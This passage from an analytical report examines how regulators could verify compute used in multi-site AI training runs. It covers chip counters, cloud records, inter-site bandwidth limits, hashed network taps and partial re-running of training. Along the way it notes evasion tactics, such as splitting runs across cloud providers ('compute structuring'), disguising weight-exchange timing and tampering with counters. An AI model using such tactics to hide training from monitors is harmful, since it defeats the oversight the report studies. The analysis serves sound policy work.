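A register also doesn't show what the chips are doing. Counters on each chip that recorded the operations performed for each run would almost completely solve the problem of adding up compute across sites. H100s already have counters for engineers to use, but a determined owner could probably tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

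### Records kept by cloud companies

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data the chips exchange. If one company rents out all 23 sites, it can add up a customer's use across them at almost no extra cost. Egan and Heim have proposed that cloud companies track chip-hours and warn customers as they approach a legal threshold, without looking at their code or data.

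A customer could evade this by using several companies. At Meta's speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours. If each company issued a warning at half that amount, a customer who divided the work equally among three companies would trigger no warnings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls this "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. It suggests that companies look at how much data a customer's chips exchange and with which internet addresses.

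They would need to share this information with each other or with the government. Even then, a customer could disguise the pattern. INTELLECT-1's nodes exchanged weights about every 38 minutes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points out that the nodes could have varied this interval to make the pattern less recognizable.

Automatic classifiers also help somewhat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one that used measurements such as power and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But its accuracy falls when customers spread training over several companies, and no one has systematically tested it against customers who try to fool it. Cloud records also don't cover companies such as Google and Meta when they train on their own chips. Covering that training would require a separate duty to keep and share records.

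### Limits on links between sites

Some proposals would slow the connections between groups of chips so that no one could combine the groups for a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one such idea from a BIS request for comments, which would limit each chip's communication with chips outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

This limit still allows a large site a lot of bandwidth, because the site has so many chips. The smallest of Epoch AI's 23 sites would have about 113,000, which could together send 0.9 petabits per second at the limit. If each site were an approved group, an exchange in Epoch AI's ring would take about 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2. This would slow a run with five-second steps by about half if the chips waited for each exchange, and by much less if they kept computing. If the sites merged the same model rarely, they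 would use only about 1% of the permitted bandwidth, even without compression.

A limit on each site's total traffic could be much tighter, but it would also affect ordinary services. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that sending tokens to a user one at a time adds about 200 bytes of packaging for each token. A site sending 50 million tokens per second this way would need 80 gigabits per second, more than the 53 that rare merging would need for a model the size of DeepSeek-V4. The operator could package the tokens more efficiently, but traffic volume alone still wouldn't distinguish training from serving users.

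*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training while allowing other legitimate work, and such a limit may not exist. It also cites a warning from Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose own proposal includes this kind of limit, that the long-term value of such limits is increasingly doubtful.

### Taps on the network

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would record all the traffic entering and leaving a data center without revealing its contents. It computes a hash of each message, a short code that changes if anyone alters the message. The operator keeps the messages, and the inspector receives only the hashes. Later the inspector can pick some hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching messages to a secure facility, which checks that they came from declared work.

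The device also removes ways to smuggle information, such as unusual timing or spare fields in the packets. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because optical splitters let the operator see everything that goes to the inspector. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device, but they haven't built one.

Random checks require little work. If an operator has misreported 0.1% of its records, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. An inspector who wanted that chance at each of 23 sites would need about 74,000 checks, which computers could probably handle.

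Storage is a much bigger problem. The design assumes that most traffic is users' questions and the model's answers. In Epoch AI's ring, each site would send about 290 terabytes of gradients at every step, or more than 500 million terabytes over 1.8 million steps. At $20 per terabyte of disk space, storing this would cost around $10 billion per site, or $240 billion for all 23. If the sites merged their updates rarely and compressed them heavily, the total would fall to about $1.2 billion.

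An operator might avoid most of this cost by storing copies of the weights and recomputing the gradients when an inspector asked for them. Or the treaty could treat the 23 sites as one facility and put taps only on its connections to the outside world. Inspectors would then have to make sure no one had tapped or spliced the thousands of kilometers of fiber between the sites.

To tell only whether two sites are training together, an inspector might not need the contents of the traffic. A meter that recorded only the volume on each link would show gradient-sized bursts every few seconds in a synchronous run. It would be cheaper than the full device and reveal less, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* gives good reasons to expect that it could miss runs that merge only rarely.

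### Re-running part of the training

An inspector could also check a run by repeating some of it. Under Yonadav Shavit's proposal, the developer regularly saves the weights during training, and inspectors re-run selected parts of the training on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the developer probably did the training it declared.

Checking a training run by repeating part of it works well for multi-site training, because an inspector can check one site's share separately. In Epoch AI's plan, an average site would have 161,000 chips and compute for 4.8 seconds per step. A verification center with 10,000 similar chips could repeat that site's share of one step in about 77 seconds. If the sites merged their results only rarely, the inspector could also check one site over many steps without data from the others.

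The method of re-running declared work isn't ready for this use. Large computing systems don't always produce exactly the same numbers twice, so a cheating developer could explain away small differences. The method also can't reveal a run that the developer never declared, so it has to be combined with a complete account of the chips.

### Secrecy, intrusion and borders

Developers have good reason to worry about their secrets, because the MIRI draft would give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data for a monitored run. Inspectors couldn't take storage devices out of the building, but they could remember what they had read. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the draft's risks, but think these risks are worth accepting because they consider uncontrolled AI development much more dangerous. Cankaya and colleagues offer better protection for traffic by using hashes, which disclose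 almost nothing. But their approach still needs a secure facility to examine the selected messages, and they leave the design of that facility to others.

Scher and colleagues would extend the intrusion beyond data centers by restricting AI research and having countries monitor the researchers. In response to concerns about government power, they argue that safeguards against misuse, such as transparency and narrowly defined authority, are probably possible, and that a few people controlling superintelligence would threaten freedom more. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is near has little reason to accept that comparison. The case for listing a developer's sites and chips doesn't depend on the comparison, since most of that information is already in the company's own accounts.

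Runs that cross borders raise a different problem, because a cloud customer who faces strict rules in one country can rent chips in another. The EU AI Act partly avoids this by covering models sold in the EU wherever their developers trained them, but it doesn't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use abroad. The MIRI draft makes each country responsible for the companies in its jurisdiction and requires American and Chinese inspectors at "the training facility", which implies a single site. With a threshold as low as 10²² operations, each country's share of a large run would usually need approval on its own. With a threshold of 10²⁶, two countries could each host just over half that amount, and a rule that counted only domestic operations would miss the run.

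Volunteer projects are even harder to regulate because they may have no single owner responsible for reporting. Epoch AI concludes that they limit which models a government can regulate through large data centers. The largest volunteer project had used less than 10²⁴ operations by late 2025, which is far below the thresholds in current law but above the level that would require approval under the MIRI draft.
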